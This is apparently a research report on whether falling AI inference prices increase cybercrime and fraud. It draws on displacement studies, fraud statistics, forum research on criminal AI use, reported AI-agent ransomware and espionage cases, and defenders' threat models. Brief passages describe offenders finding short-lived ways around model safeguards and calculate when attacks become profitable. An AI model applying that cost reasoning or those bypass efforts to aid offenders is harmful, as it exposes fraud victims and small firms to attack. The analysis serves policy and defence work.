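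These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which doesn't establish the cause. The evaluations also looked mainly for crime that had moved to nearby places, and found it in 23 per cent of those checks. Only 5 per cent of all checks looked for changes in timing, but 36 per cent of those found one. Fourteen per cent looked for changes of target, and 33 per cent of those found one. These rates may be higher because evaluators checked mainly where they already suspected such changes, but the overall average could also understate how often offenders adapt.

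Burglars have practical reasons not to move, since they know certain streets well and working in an unfamiliar area takes effort and carries unknown risks. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43 per cent said they would look for another target if something prevented them from committing an offence. Distance matters much less online, where a search may find a similar service in minutes, so evidence from payment fraud and online criminal markets is more relevant to AI.

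### Chip cards and online fraud

Chip cards are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe, but the chip doesn't protect online purchases, where the buyer just types in the card's details. Thieves with stolen card details could therefore use them online instead of making counterfeit cards. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that in many countries that adopted chips in the 2000s, the rate of online and other remote card fraud rose sharply straight afterwards. In Britain, remote fraud made up 70 per cent of all card fraud by 2015, about a decade after the change, according to Digital Transactions.

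Online shopping was also growing, so totals and shares are misleading. On American debit networks such as Visa and Mastercard, remote payments grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. At a constant 14 cents of fraud per $100 spent, that growth alone would have raised remote fraud from about $500 million to $2.5 billion a year, even if no counterfeiter had moved online.

The United States began to switch to chip cards in 2015. The Federal Reserve (2018) estimates that the chip's share of in-person spending rose from 3 to 26 per cent between 2015 and 2016. Counterfeit card fraud fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Even if the whole $0.4 billion fall in counterfeit fraud had moved online, displacement would explain only a third of the $1.2 billion rise in remote fraud. It could explain more if counterfeit fraud would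 otherwise have kept growing.

Hayashi compared remote fraud with remote spending and found no surge after the switch to chip cards. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, remote debit card fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, then by less than two cents over the next two years. This compares one country before and after the switch, so it can't isolate the effect of chips.

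One likely reason is that counterfeiters didn't have to move online. American cards kept their magnetic stripes, and many shops didn't require a PIN. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) reports that in-person debit fraud still cost 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023 on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The rate was 1 cent in Australia and 0.7 cents in the European Economic Area, although those figures include credit cards. Another possible reason is that American banks and shops already had good tools against online fraud by 2015, which would have made it less attractive to counterfeiters.

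Displacement also isn't necessarily permanent. Australia and France later brought their remote fraud rates down with stronger identity checks and better monitoring of payments.

### Takedowns of attack services

*Booters* are services that flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and many customers are young gamers with little technical skill. Police have closed booters repeatedly, so researchers have measured how quickly the attacks return.

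Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks with a network of decoy machines and fitted a model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = trend + season + β · intervention

The intervention variable is 1 in the weeks after a police action and 0 otherwise, so if its coefficient is β, the proportional change in attacks is e^β − 1. For an American operation in December 2018, β was −0.393, which means attacks fell by 32 per cent.

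*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to four datasets to study two further waves of takedowns. The last column of the table shows the fall in attacks multiplied by the share of the year it lasted.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its booter market | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
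| April 2018: police close Webstresser, the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| December 2018: police seize 15 web addresses and arrest three operators | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |
| December 2022: police seize 49 addresses | 13–43%, depending on the data | about 6 weeks | 1.5–5% |
| May 2023: police seize 13 addresses | no clear effect | – | – |

These estimates may be too high. Collier and colleagues first looked for unusual drops in the data and then matched them to known events, which makes it easier to find an apparent effect. In two of Vu and colleagues' four datasets, attacks also fell significantly around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. But *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), which used data from an internet exchange and two internet providers, also found a temporary fall in attack traffic around the 2018 operation.

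After the first wave of seizures in December 2022, 25 of the 48 affected booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most of their new addresses closely resembled the old ones, but they attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits. The number of attacks still recovered within about six weeks. Many customers had probably found another booter, since the two largest survived both waves and small new ones kept appearing. A quarter of the visitors to seized sites had tried more than one seized site, so they already knew of alternatives. After the second wave, in May 2023, all 11 affected booters returned.

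However, a small obstacle can stop many customers. When PayPal closed the accounts of a booter called vDOS, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The service was the same, but customers had to learn an unfamiliar way to pay. Some of the other 89 per cent may have moved to booters that still took PayPal, so the figure doesn't show how many gave up.

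Warnings can also keep people from starting. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The American comparison makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study. British growth resumed within a few months of the campaign's end.

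### Closures of darknet markets

Darknet markets are hidden websites that sell drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used Bitcoin payments to track what happened after 24 of them closed. Police raided nine, the administrators of twelve stole users' money and disappeared, and three closed voluntarily.

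Total trade across the markets recovered within nine days on average, and within three days in the median case. The researchers also estimated how many regular users would normally have returned to the closed market. Five days after a closure, 85 per cent of that number were using another market. The markets were very close substitutes because buyers could use the same software and currency, and often buy from the same kind of seller.

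The users who moved were also the most active. Their median total trade was about $3,900, compared with $390 for those who didn't move. A closure can therefore drive away many occasional users and still have little effect on sales.

Payment records give an incomplete picture because not every Bitcoin address can be linked to a user or a market. The study also had no control group. A study summarised by Collier and colleagues found that the number of active drug dealers stayed lower for about two months after Operation Onymous, a large police action in 2014. Sales and the number of sellers can evidently recover at different speeds.

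Displacement can also be predictable enough for police to exploit. On average, 66 per cent of the users who moved in the first week went to the same market. When AlphaBay closed in 2017, many of its users moved to Hansa, a market that Dutch police were secretly running.

### What makes offenders switch?

In these cases, displacement was greatest when the substitute was similar to the original and easy to learn. Darknet buyers had to change little except the web address, and most regular users moved within days. Booter customers took weeks, perhaps because they had to find a service that still worked. Few vDOS customers learned to use Bitcoin.

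In economic theory, the substitute's price should matter too, but these cases hardly test that. Booters charged similar amounts before and after the takedowns, and no darknet closure made the remaining markets much cheaper. The claim that cheaper substitutes cause more displacement therefore depends on the reasoning behind the profit formula, which is that a lower cost per attempt makes switching worthwhile for more offenders.

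The offenders also differ between cases, and their motives could explain some of the difference in displacement. A professional drug dealer has more reason to look for a new market than a teenager has to look for a new way to disrupt an online game.

### What an account ban achieves

The closest substitute for a lost AI account is another account with the same company. It gives access to the same model and requires no new skills, and some resellers of stolen access promise free replacements. The price of inference has little effect on this kind of displacement.

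Suppose an offender makes $100 a day after paying $10 for tokens. A ban stops work for two days and a new account costs $20, so each ban costs the offender $220. To halve the offender's income, the AI company would have to ban a new account about every four days. A tenfold fall in token prices would save the offender $9 a day, enough to offset a ban every 26 days. Cheaper inference can cancel the effect of occasional bans on heavy users, but it helps them little if the company quickly recognises them when they return.

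Companies can also act against resellers. Some booters sold attack capacity to smaller booters, and the top ten suppliers received 97 per cent of the automated requests that Vu and colleagues recorded on seized sites. If access to AI models is as concentrated, closing one large supplier would interrupt many offenders at once, but the booter evidence suggests they would find other suppliers within weeks.

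If an offender can't get back into the original service, the next substitute is a rival company's model or an open-weight model, which may be several months behind. This is also the situation when a developer restricts a new model from the start. The delay then depends on two things: how long it takes for an unrestricted model to become capable enough, and how long it takes for that ability to become affordable. If these happen in parallel, the delay in years is the larger of

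*g* and ln(*c*/*v*)/ln(*k*)

Here *g* is the wait for a capable model, *c* is what the task would cost today, *v* is the most the offender can afford to spend on it, and *k* is the factor by which the price of a given ability falls each year. The table uses an assumed *g* of six months and a *k* of 5 to 10, the range Gundlach and colleagues measured.

| Cost today, relative to what the offender can afford | Delay if prices fall 10-fold a year | Delay if prices fall 5-fold a year | Delay if prices stay constant |
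|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable already | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 times too expensive | 6 months | 6 months | indefinite |
| 5 times too expensive | 8 months | 12 months | indefinite |
| 20 times too expensive | 16 months | 22 months | indefinite |

Falling prices don't shorten the delay for a phishing email, which offenders can already afford. They can turn an indefinite barrier to a long search for software flaws into one that lasts a year or two. In the second row, the price becomes affordable before a capable model is available, so a faster fall in prices wouldn't help the offender.

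The argument so far rests on arithmetic and analogy, with little direct evidence. A company can count the accounts it has banned and describe what their users were doing, but it can't tell from its own records whether those people moved to a competitor or downloaded a model. It may not recognise those who return under another name. Vu and colleagues could measure recovery because they counted attacks from the whole market as well as visits to the closed sites. A comparable test of AI bans would have to follow the same offenders across several companies, for instance through the payment addresses or malicious software they reuse.

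Booter customers are also an imperfect guide to people who misuse AI. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's location, which suggests that most customers took few precautions. People who already buy stolen AI accounts have more practice at replacing them, so a ban may interrupt them for less time than a takedown interrupts booter customers. A ban could work better on casual users than the arithmetic suggests, because many may not bother to open another account. Axios reported that hackers prefer hosted models, which is consistent with banned users returning to them, but also with few hackers ever having been banned.

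### Could cheap AI replace other crimes?

Displacement can also start with a new opportunity. If AI makes one type of fraud more profitable, people who already commit other crimes may switch to it. Recorded AI-enabled crime would then grow rapidly even if the number of offenders stayed the same.

Suppose 100 offenders each use stolen cards to take $400 each from 50 people a year. All of them then switch to AI-assisted romance scams and take $1,200 each from 20 people a year. Annual losses from AI-enabled crime rise from nothing to $2.4 million, but card fraud falls by $2 million, so total losses rise by only $400,000. The number of victims falls from 5,000 to 2,000.

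The switch could still do more harm, because the losses fall on different people. Based on Hayashi's figures, cardholders bore less than a tenth of remote debit card fraud losses on networks such as Visa and Mastercard in 2019, and shops and banks bore the rest. Someone who sends their savings to a romance scammer may get nothing back.

Offenders change what they do as opportunities change. Vu and colleagues describe how discussion on HackForums, which closed its booter market in 2016, moved from technical hacking towards fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. That shift began before AI became cheap, so cheap AI can't have started it. A change in what people discuss also doesn't show which crimes they commit.

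Offenders are most likely to replace one crime entirely with another when their own time limits how much crime they can commit. A scammer who spends all day talking to victims has to give up one fraud to work on another. But if an AI agent does nearly all the work, the same person can add a new crime without dropping the old one. So as AI takes over more of the work, growth in AI-enabled crime is less likely to merely replace other offences.

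## Has AI-enabled crime grown as AI got cheaper?

If the price of AI had been holding offenders back, the steep price falls since 2023 should have led to more attempts, targets with less money, more new offenders, and lower earnings for people who write scam messages or criminal software. Reported fraud losses in the United States have risen every year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they were growing faster before then. British losses in 2025 were slightly below their 2021 level.

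### Losses before and after ChatGPT

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) testimony to Congress. That is 27 per cent more than the $12.5 billion reported for 2024 in Hoodline's *Scam Surge Soaks Americans for $15.9 Billion as Feds Sound Alarm* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion. The FTC and FBI totals overlap because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI.

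| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Losses reported to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | about $3 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | over $6 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | nearly $9 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | over $10 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $15.9 billion |

The FBI's total for internet crime losses grew almost two and a half times in the two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect, then doubled over the next three. If the earlier growth rate had continued, losses would have reached about $40 billion in 2025. Crediting AI with all the growth since 2022 would be as wrong as concluding from this shortfall that AI prevented half of all internet crime. Growth also slowed only in percentage terms. In dollars, losses rose by an average of $3.1 billion a year in the first period and $3.5 billion a year in the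 second.

Much of the increase could also come from victims reporting fraud more often. The FTC cites research that found only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 6 per cent, reported losses would rise by 25 per cent without any additional fraud.

Offenders who target British victims can buy the same AI models at the same prices as those who target Americans, but British payment fraud losses have not grown. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking trade body UK Finance, puts them at £1.28 billion in 2025, compared with £1.31 billion in 2021. Losses reported to the FBI tripled over the same period. The two sources count different things, since UK Finance collects its figures from banks and card companies, while more than half of the FBI's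 total involves cryptocurrency. Still, cheaper AI alone can't explain the difference between the two trends.

### More attempts, smaller targets?

British card fraud looks like what the theory predicts. Cases rose 11 per cent in 2025 to a record 3.8 million, while losses hardly changed. UK Finance describes a move towards "higher volume, lower value" crime. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

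Most of that change came too early for AI to have caused it. In remote card fraud, the average loss fell from about £300 in 2016 to £178 in 2022 and £132 in 2025, so nearly three-quarters of the fall had happened by 2022. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to extra security checks, such as one-time passcodes, which criminals now trick people into revealing.

The number of remote card fraud cases fits the AI explanation better. It changed little between 2020 and 2023, then rose by a third in 2024 and by another 13 per cent in 2025. Models that write convincing messages might have helped criminals obtain more passcodes. But UK Finance doesn't count how many of these cases involved AI, and the timing is consistent with models becoming more capable as well as with them becoming cheaper.

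Individual losses have grown in scams where victims send the money themselves. In Britain, total losses from these scams rose by 19 per cent in 2025, while the number of cases rose by 7 per cent. The FTC says people who lost $100,000 or more account for much of the increase in American losses. The average loss in cryptocurrency scams rose from $782 to $2,764 in a year, according to figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, reported by Investment Executive.

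This doesn't rule out a growing number of small thefts, because people who lose $50 may not bother to report it. A few very large losses can also raise the average even as offenders target more poor people. But if the main effect of cheap AI has been to make poorer people profitable to target, it doesn't show in these totals.

Scam attempts may be rising faster than successful scams. In UK Finance's report, the security company BioCatch says attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025. That is much faster than the growth in either cases or losses, as the theory predicts. However, BioCatch sells fraud detection, and better detection also raises the number of attempts a company records.

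The types of scam that grew suggest that payment checks matter. British losses to "CEO fraud" fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021, and losses to scammers posing as banks or police were the lowest since 2020, even though cloned voices should be particularly useful for impersonating a chief executive or a bank. Banks can check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay. That helps less against investment and romance scams, where the victim means to pay the person scamming them, and losses to both reached record highs. Some of those scams probably began years earlier, because UK Finance records a loss only once someone has confirmed the fraud.

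### How much recorded crime involves AI?

The FBI began to label complaints as AI-related in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. It applied the label to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses. Investment scams accounted for 71 per cent of the AI-related losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints of this type | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
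|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $13,000 | $1,100 |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 | $9,000 |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payments. The AI-related cases cost victims more on average than other cases, but AI-related romance and technical support scams cost less than others of their kind. These differences are weak evidence of what AI adds to a scam. For example, victims may mention AI only when they notice a fake video, and scams with fake videos could differ from others in many ways.

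Victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message or the code that broke into their computer. The FBI argues that many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI may have been involved. The ransomware figures are especially incomplete, because they usually leave out lost business and some companies don't report their losses.

Tests on the messages themselves find far more use of AI. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security company Barracuda, estimated that by April 2025 AI wrote about half of the spam in their data but only about 14 per cent of the business email compromise messages. Detectors make mistakes, but the gap suggests that price is not the main obstacle to using AI. A model can write a business email compromise message for less than a cent, and the average loss in a complaint about this kind of fraud is $123,000,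 so fraudsters would have adopted AI fastest there if price were holding them back.

Other estimates count much more fraud as AI-enabled. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, connects AI with over £576 million of British losses. That is UK Finance's total for all scams in which victims sent the money themselves, whether or not AI was involved. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a consumer group's estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. The group's AI estimate and its $148 billion total are each about seven times the corresponding FBI figure. Multiplying both by seven corrects for victims who report nothing, but not for those who report a scam without knowing that AI was involved.

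### Do scammers who use AI earn more?

INTERPOL (2026) reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The ratio matches a Chainalysis estimate and may come from it. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports Chainalysis's finding that scam operations with visible links to sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million and received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with $719,000 and 3.89 transfers for the rest.

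Those figures measure revenue, so they don't subtract the costs of wages, laundering or AI tools. Chainalysis counted known scammers as AI users if they had paid for AI tools through the blockchain. Large operations can more easily afford these tools and have more use for them, so the difference in revenue could be due to their size even if the tools did nothing.

Suppose there are 100 large operations that each earn $5 million and 900 small ones that each earn $500,000. If 60 per cent of the large ones and 5 per cent of the small ones buy AI tools that have no effect, the buyers still average $3.07 million and the others $0.70 million, a ratio of 4.4, which is almost exactly what Chainalysis found. A better test would follow the same operations before and after they bought the tools, and compare them with similar operations that never bought them.

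The transfers offer some support for the prediction about smaller targets. If operations in both groups lasted equally long, the AI-linked ones received nine times as many transfers but only 4.5 times as much money, so their average transfer was half the size. But large operations may have specialised in smaller payments before they bought any AI.

Chainalysis also revises its totals heavily as it identifies more criminal accounts. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of illicit cryptocurrency volume for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, a year after the first figure was published. An apparent rise or fall between two years can therefore depend on how long the company has had to investigate each year.

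### What offenders do with AI

The most detailed study of offenders' discussions is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language instructions). They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

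Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model selected the other 2,603 as relevant to vibe coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads were essential because the model's selection made vibe coding look much more common than it was. About a fifth of the threads it selected were unrelated to vibe coding.

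The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and analysed another 575 of them. The added threads average about 11,000 a month, up from 2,600 before. That suggests much more interest in AI, although the archive may also have grown, and many threads that match a word such as "model" aren't about crime.

Forum members used AI mostly for schemes that were already highly automated and earned little from each attempt. They filled websites with AI-written articles to attract search traffic and advertising money, ran fake social media accounts, and produced text, pictures and voices for romance scams. Some made and sold ebooks. The small schemes typically earned a few hundred dollars a week, and people still had to edit the output and keep platforms from detecting it.

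Beginners got little from AI. They asked for free access to criminal chatbots, but the researchers found no significant evidence that these helped them learn or build working tools. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code because they could recognise and correct the model's mistakes. Even after Claude became widely used on the forums in early 2026, beginners complained that they couldn't get useful results. Others finished software with AI but couldn't make money from it.

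The researchers also found almost no discussion before 2026 of using agents to run criminal services, and no market for such help. By mid-2026, some members had agents doing routine administration and managing fake accounts, but there was still no sign of a wider reorganisation of the trade. In Collier and Clayton's earlier interviews, tedious maintenance was one of the main reasons people left the business, so automating it could become more important than help with code.

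The schemes that adopted AI became crowded. As AI summaries in search results reduced visits to websites, operators produced even more pages, which lowered the return on each. Romance scammers complained that some potential victims preferred openly artificial companions and that others had become suspicious of automated messages. A few returned to personal conversations because they could charge more for them. Cheaper production seems to have increased output but reduced what each item earned, much as Herley and Florêncio's theory of phishing predicts.

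From late 2024, members complained that ways around safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, but found them slower and less useful. In 2023, one seller charged $1 for each fake nude image of a real person. The researchers take such paid services as a sign that safeguards put these images out of reach for many people, and suggest tracking the price to see how well safeguards work.

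Some posts also show that cost matters. Many users quickly hit the usage limits on their AI accounts and looked for cheap premium ones. One said that letting a model work unsupervised on a large program would use up their credit within a day. These complaints concern long programming jobs, where token bills are largest, so they are weak evidence that cost matters for fraudulent messages.

The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and private conversations. It gives little direct information about professional fraud, and members may have moved to Telegram or Discord. The researchers reply that useful techniques normally spread, and that if AI had transformed hacking, someone would by now be selling tools or guides on the forums. That is reasonable, but it is hard to tell why people aren't discussing a technique. Discussion of automated article writing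 declined after an early peak, and the researchers think this may be because the technique had started to work well enough that people no longer needed advice.

There is also no clear evidence that AI has reduced demand for criminal labour. Forum members reported falling prices for software work in 2026, but this is weak evidence because much of that work was legitimate and the complaints coincided with better coding models. INTERPOL describes scam centres as a growing worldwide business that involves hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked. If AI were replacing these workers faster than the business expanded, their number should be falling. A centre might also use AI to make each worker more productive and then hire more workers.

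### Reported attacks

The JadePuffer case of 2026 came closest to an automated ransomware business. According to findings from the security company Sysdig, reported by Axios, one hacker used AI agents to write attack code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. At one point, an agent rewrote its code in 31 seconds and continued. A Sysdig specialist said that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to run a similar operation.

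Expel's Aaron Walton pointed out that the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack didn't encrypt the victim's data in a way that would allow its recovery. The hacker couldn't have collected a payment through an invented address, and victims have little reason to pay for data that nobody can restore. The case shows that agents can do much of the technical work of an attack, but it doesn't show that the attack made money.

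Axios also described a lone hacker who used AI to carry out a cloud attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks, according to the security company Sygnia. Another company, Elastic, found a fraud that relied partly on AI-written malware and targeted Mexican financial organisations. Conor Sherman of Sysdig said that attackers were trying for goals they "might not have gone after" before. Cheaper attempts should have that effect, but so should better models. The article doesn't say how much the attackers spent on AI in any of these cases.

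AI companies can see more of what their users do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a cyber-espionage group had used its coding agent to coordinate common hacking tools. Hughes and his co-authors cite a rebuttal that pointed to a high failure rate. Spies don't need an attack to pay for itself, so even an undisputed case would be weak evidence of whether cheaper AI makes crime profitable. The romance scams that Anthropic reported in September 2026 are more relevant, but a few cases can't show how common such scams are or whether they increased after a price cut.

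Companies choose which cases to publish, and security firms benefit when customers worry about AI. Their reports may still be accurate, but an increase in the number of reports could reflect more crime, more investigation or more press interest.

### Could the records reveal an effect of price?

The total cost of cybercrime is too uncertain to reveal a modest effect. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and warned that commercial incentives may have inflated many of the headline figures from security vendors. The research group built its own estimate from surveys of victims and figures for security spending:

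| Type of cost | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Money lost by individuals | about $200 billion |
| Losses and response costs of businesses | about $200 billion |
| Additional spending on defence | about $100 billion |
| Total | about $500 billion |

The 90 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the total by 20 per cent, it would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach damage thresholds that some AI companies use in their safety policies. GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete to show such an increase directly. The often-quoted figure of $442 billion for global fraud losses is no more precise. INTERPOL attributes it to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and calls it "one estimate" in a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*.

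Better totals still wouldn't separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of greater ability. Between 2022 and 2026, models became cheaper and more capable at the same time, and capable open-weight models became easier to get. A before-and-after comparison combines all of these changes with whatever else affected crime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* mentions one such comparison, which found more reports of cryptocurrency scams and more abusive internet addresses after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was new, useful and cheap, so even if it caused the increase, the comparison can't show which of those qualities mattered.

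A price change without a new model, such as the doubling of Gemini 4 prices on 1 December 2026, would be a better test. If cost limits crime, criminal use of the Gemini 4 models should fall compared with use of similar models whose prices stayed the same. Use through stolen accounts should hardly change, because thieves don't pay the bill. Google and its competitors have the records to make this comparison, though the records would leave out misuse the companies didn't detect.

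### What has limited the disruption?

The cost of AI is a poor explanation for the limited change in ordinary online fraud, because free chatbots could already write the messages in 2023. Cost is a more convincing explanation for the limited use of long agent runs and fully automated romance scams. Forum members ran out of credit on large programming jobs, and scam-compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were cheaper than model access.

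AI's role in fraud is hard to see, which probably explains much of its apparent absence from fraud statistics. AI wrote about half of the spam in one large collection, while the FBI applied its AI label to 0.4 per cent of phishing complaints. But a large rise in total fraud losses would be harder to miss than AI's role in them, and British losses have barely changed since 2021.

Habit best explains why low-level hackers made little use of AI, since they already had methods that worked. Ready-made scripts were cheap and reliable, so few offenders needed a model to write new ones. Beginners also lacked the skill to correct a model's mistakes or make money from working software. Safeguards added enough trouble to discourage casual users, but are less likely to have stopped organised groups that can buy replacement accounts or run their own models.

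These explanations may not hold for long. Most of the forum evidence predates the widespread use of coding agents, and the collection ends in July 2026, before the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A beginner who couldn't use a chatbot to hack in 2025 may now be able to give the whole job to an agent. That beginner would then have to pay for the agent's tokens, an expense earlier beginners never got far enough to face.

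## How should threat models and defences change?

A threat model is a defender's explicit assumptions about who may attack, with what resources, and against what. Defenders can't guard against everything, so they rule out attacks that would cost the attacker more than they would bring in. A dental practice can ignore an attack that takes an expert three months to prepare, because the practice isn't worth three months of an expert's time. Carlini and colleagues note that, until recently, attackers could almost never put that much work into each target and still attack many people.

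Cheap inference matters most to defenders who relied on being unprofitable to attack. A foreign ministry already has to expect skilled, tailored attacks from people who don't need to make money, so falling token prices change little for it.

### Which assumptions does cheap AI weaken?

Falling prices most weaken the assumption that small targets aren't worth attacking. In the earlier example, where an agent succeeds once in 500 attempts, each success had to bring in at least $7,585 to cover tokens and cashing out. After a year of price falls at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, that minimum would be between about $1,660 and $2,320. A firm with $5,000 to steal would become worth attacking within four months, even if models didn't improve.

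Defenders have also assumed that nobody will tailor an attack to an ordinary person. Searching a stolen mailbox with a model now costs less than a dollar, so this assumption holds only for people whose secrets are worth almost nothing.

Repeated attempts also get cheaper. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At $13.17 each, those attempts cost $1,317, or $132 after a tenfold price cut. But this assumes the defender never notices. If the defender spots 5 per cent of failed attempts and then shuts the attacker out for good, even an attacker with unlimited free attempts has only a 29 per cent chance of ever succeeding, falling to 9 per cent if the defender spots 20 per cent.

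The number of capable attackers depends more on ability and access than on price. Security specialists sort operations on a five-step scale, from amateur attempts by hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A better model might move a hobbyist up that scale, if the hobbyist can get access to it, but cheaper tokens don't. Price then determines how many hobbyists can afford to use the better model.

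Other assumptions remain true. Thieves still need somewhere to send the money, and banks can still stop a payment by requiring a second confirmation that the customer won't give.

### Which stages of an attack are expensive?

Defenders need to know what each stage of an attack costs so they can find where AI could save attackers the most. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sets out a way to do this. It argues that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it drastically cuts the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on expert skill.

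The researchers started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws. Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. The estimates combine direct expenses with the cost of an expert's time, based on someone of median skill at Google at $500,000 a year. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

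| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Building the malware or exploit | 36% | 9 |
| Researching the target | 19% | 7 |
| Stealing data or doing damage | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting the flaw | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling the infected machines | 6% | 3 |
| Installing the malware | 3% | 2 |

Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking these costs with a "basket of cyber goods", much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of groceries. Suppose the basket starts at 100, and a new model cuts the cost of building malware by 90 per cent and the cost of research by half. The index falls to about 58. If the remaining malware cost is all inference, a tenfold fall in token prices lowers the index by only another three points.

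An index like this would separate the effect of ability from the effect of price, which benchmark scores can't do. But a basket of famous attacks would miss much of what cheap inference changes, because robbing a small firm doesn't require an attack like Stuxnet. The basket would also need to include routine crimes, including attacks that are still slightly too expensive to happen. The estimates also come from a small group at one company, and an offender's labour probably costs far less than $500,000 a year.

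The paper's test results are out of date because later models are far more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. The cost shares should stay useful longer because they describe the work that attackers had to do before they had AI.

### Where does price enter a risk model?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* goes beyond costs to estimate damage. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and each model multiplies four numbers:

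expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each number for a world without useful AI, using incident data and expert review. They then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had a model with a given score on one of two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts did this for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion between them. Language models simulating experts produced estimates in large numbers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the expected damage. All four numbers contributed, though not equally in every scenario. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

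The risk model doesn't include price as an input. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, and the risk estimates depend on the AI model's benchmark score. An AI model with the same score at a tenth of the price would therefore produce the same risk estimate. An expert may have had prices in mind when estimating the number of attempts, but the risk model has no way to update that estimate when prices change. A price cut should mainly affect quantities such as the number of attackers and attempts, which the experts disagreed about much more than the chance of success.

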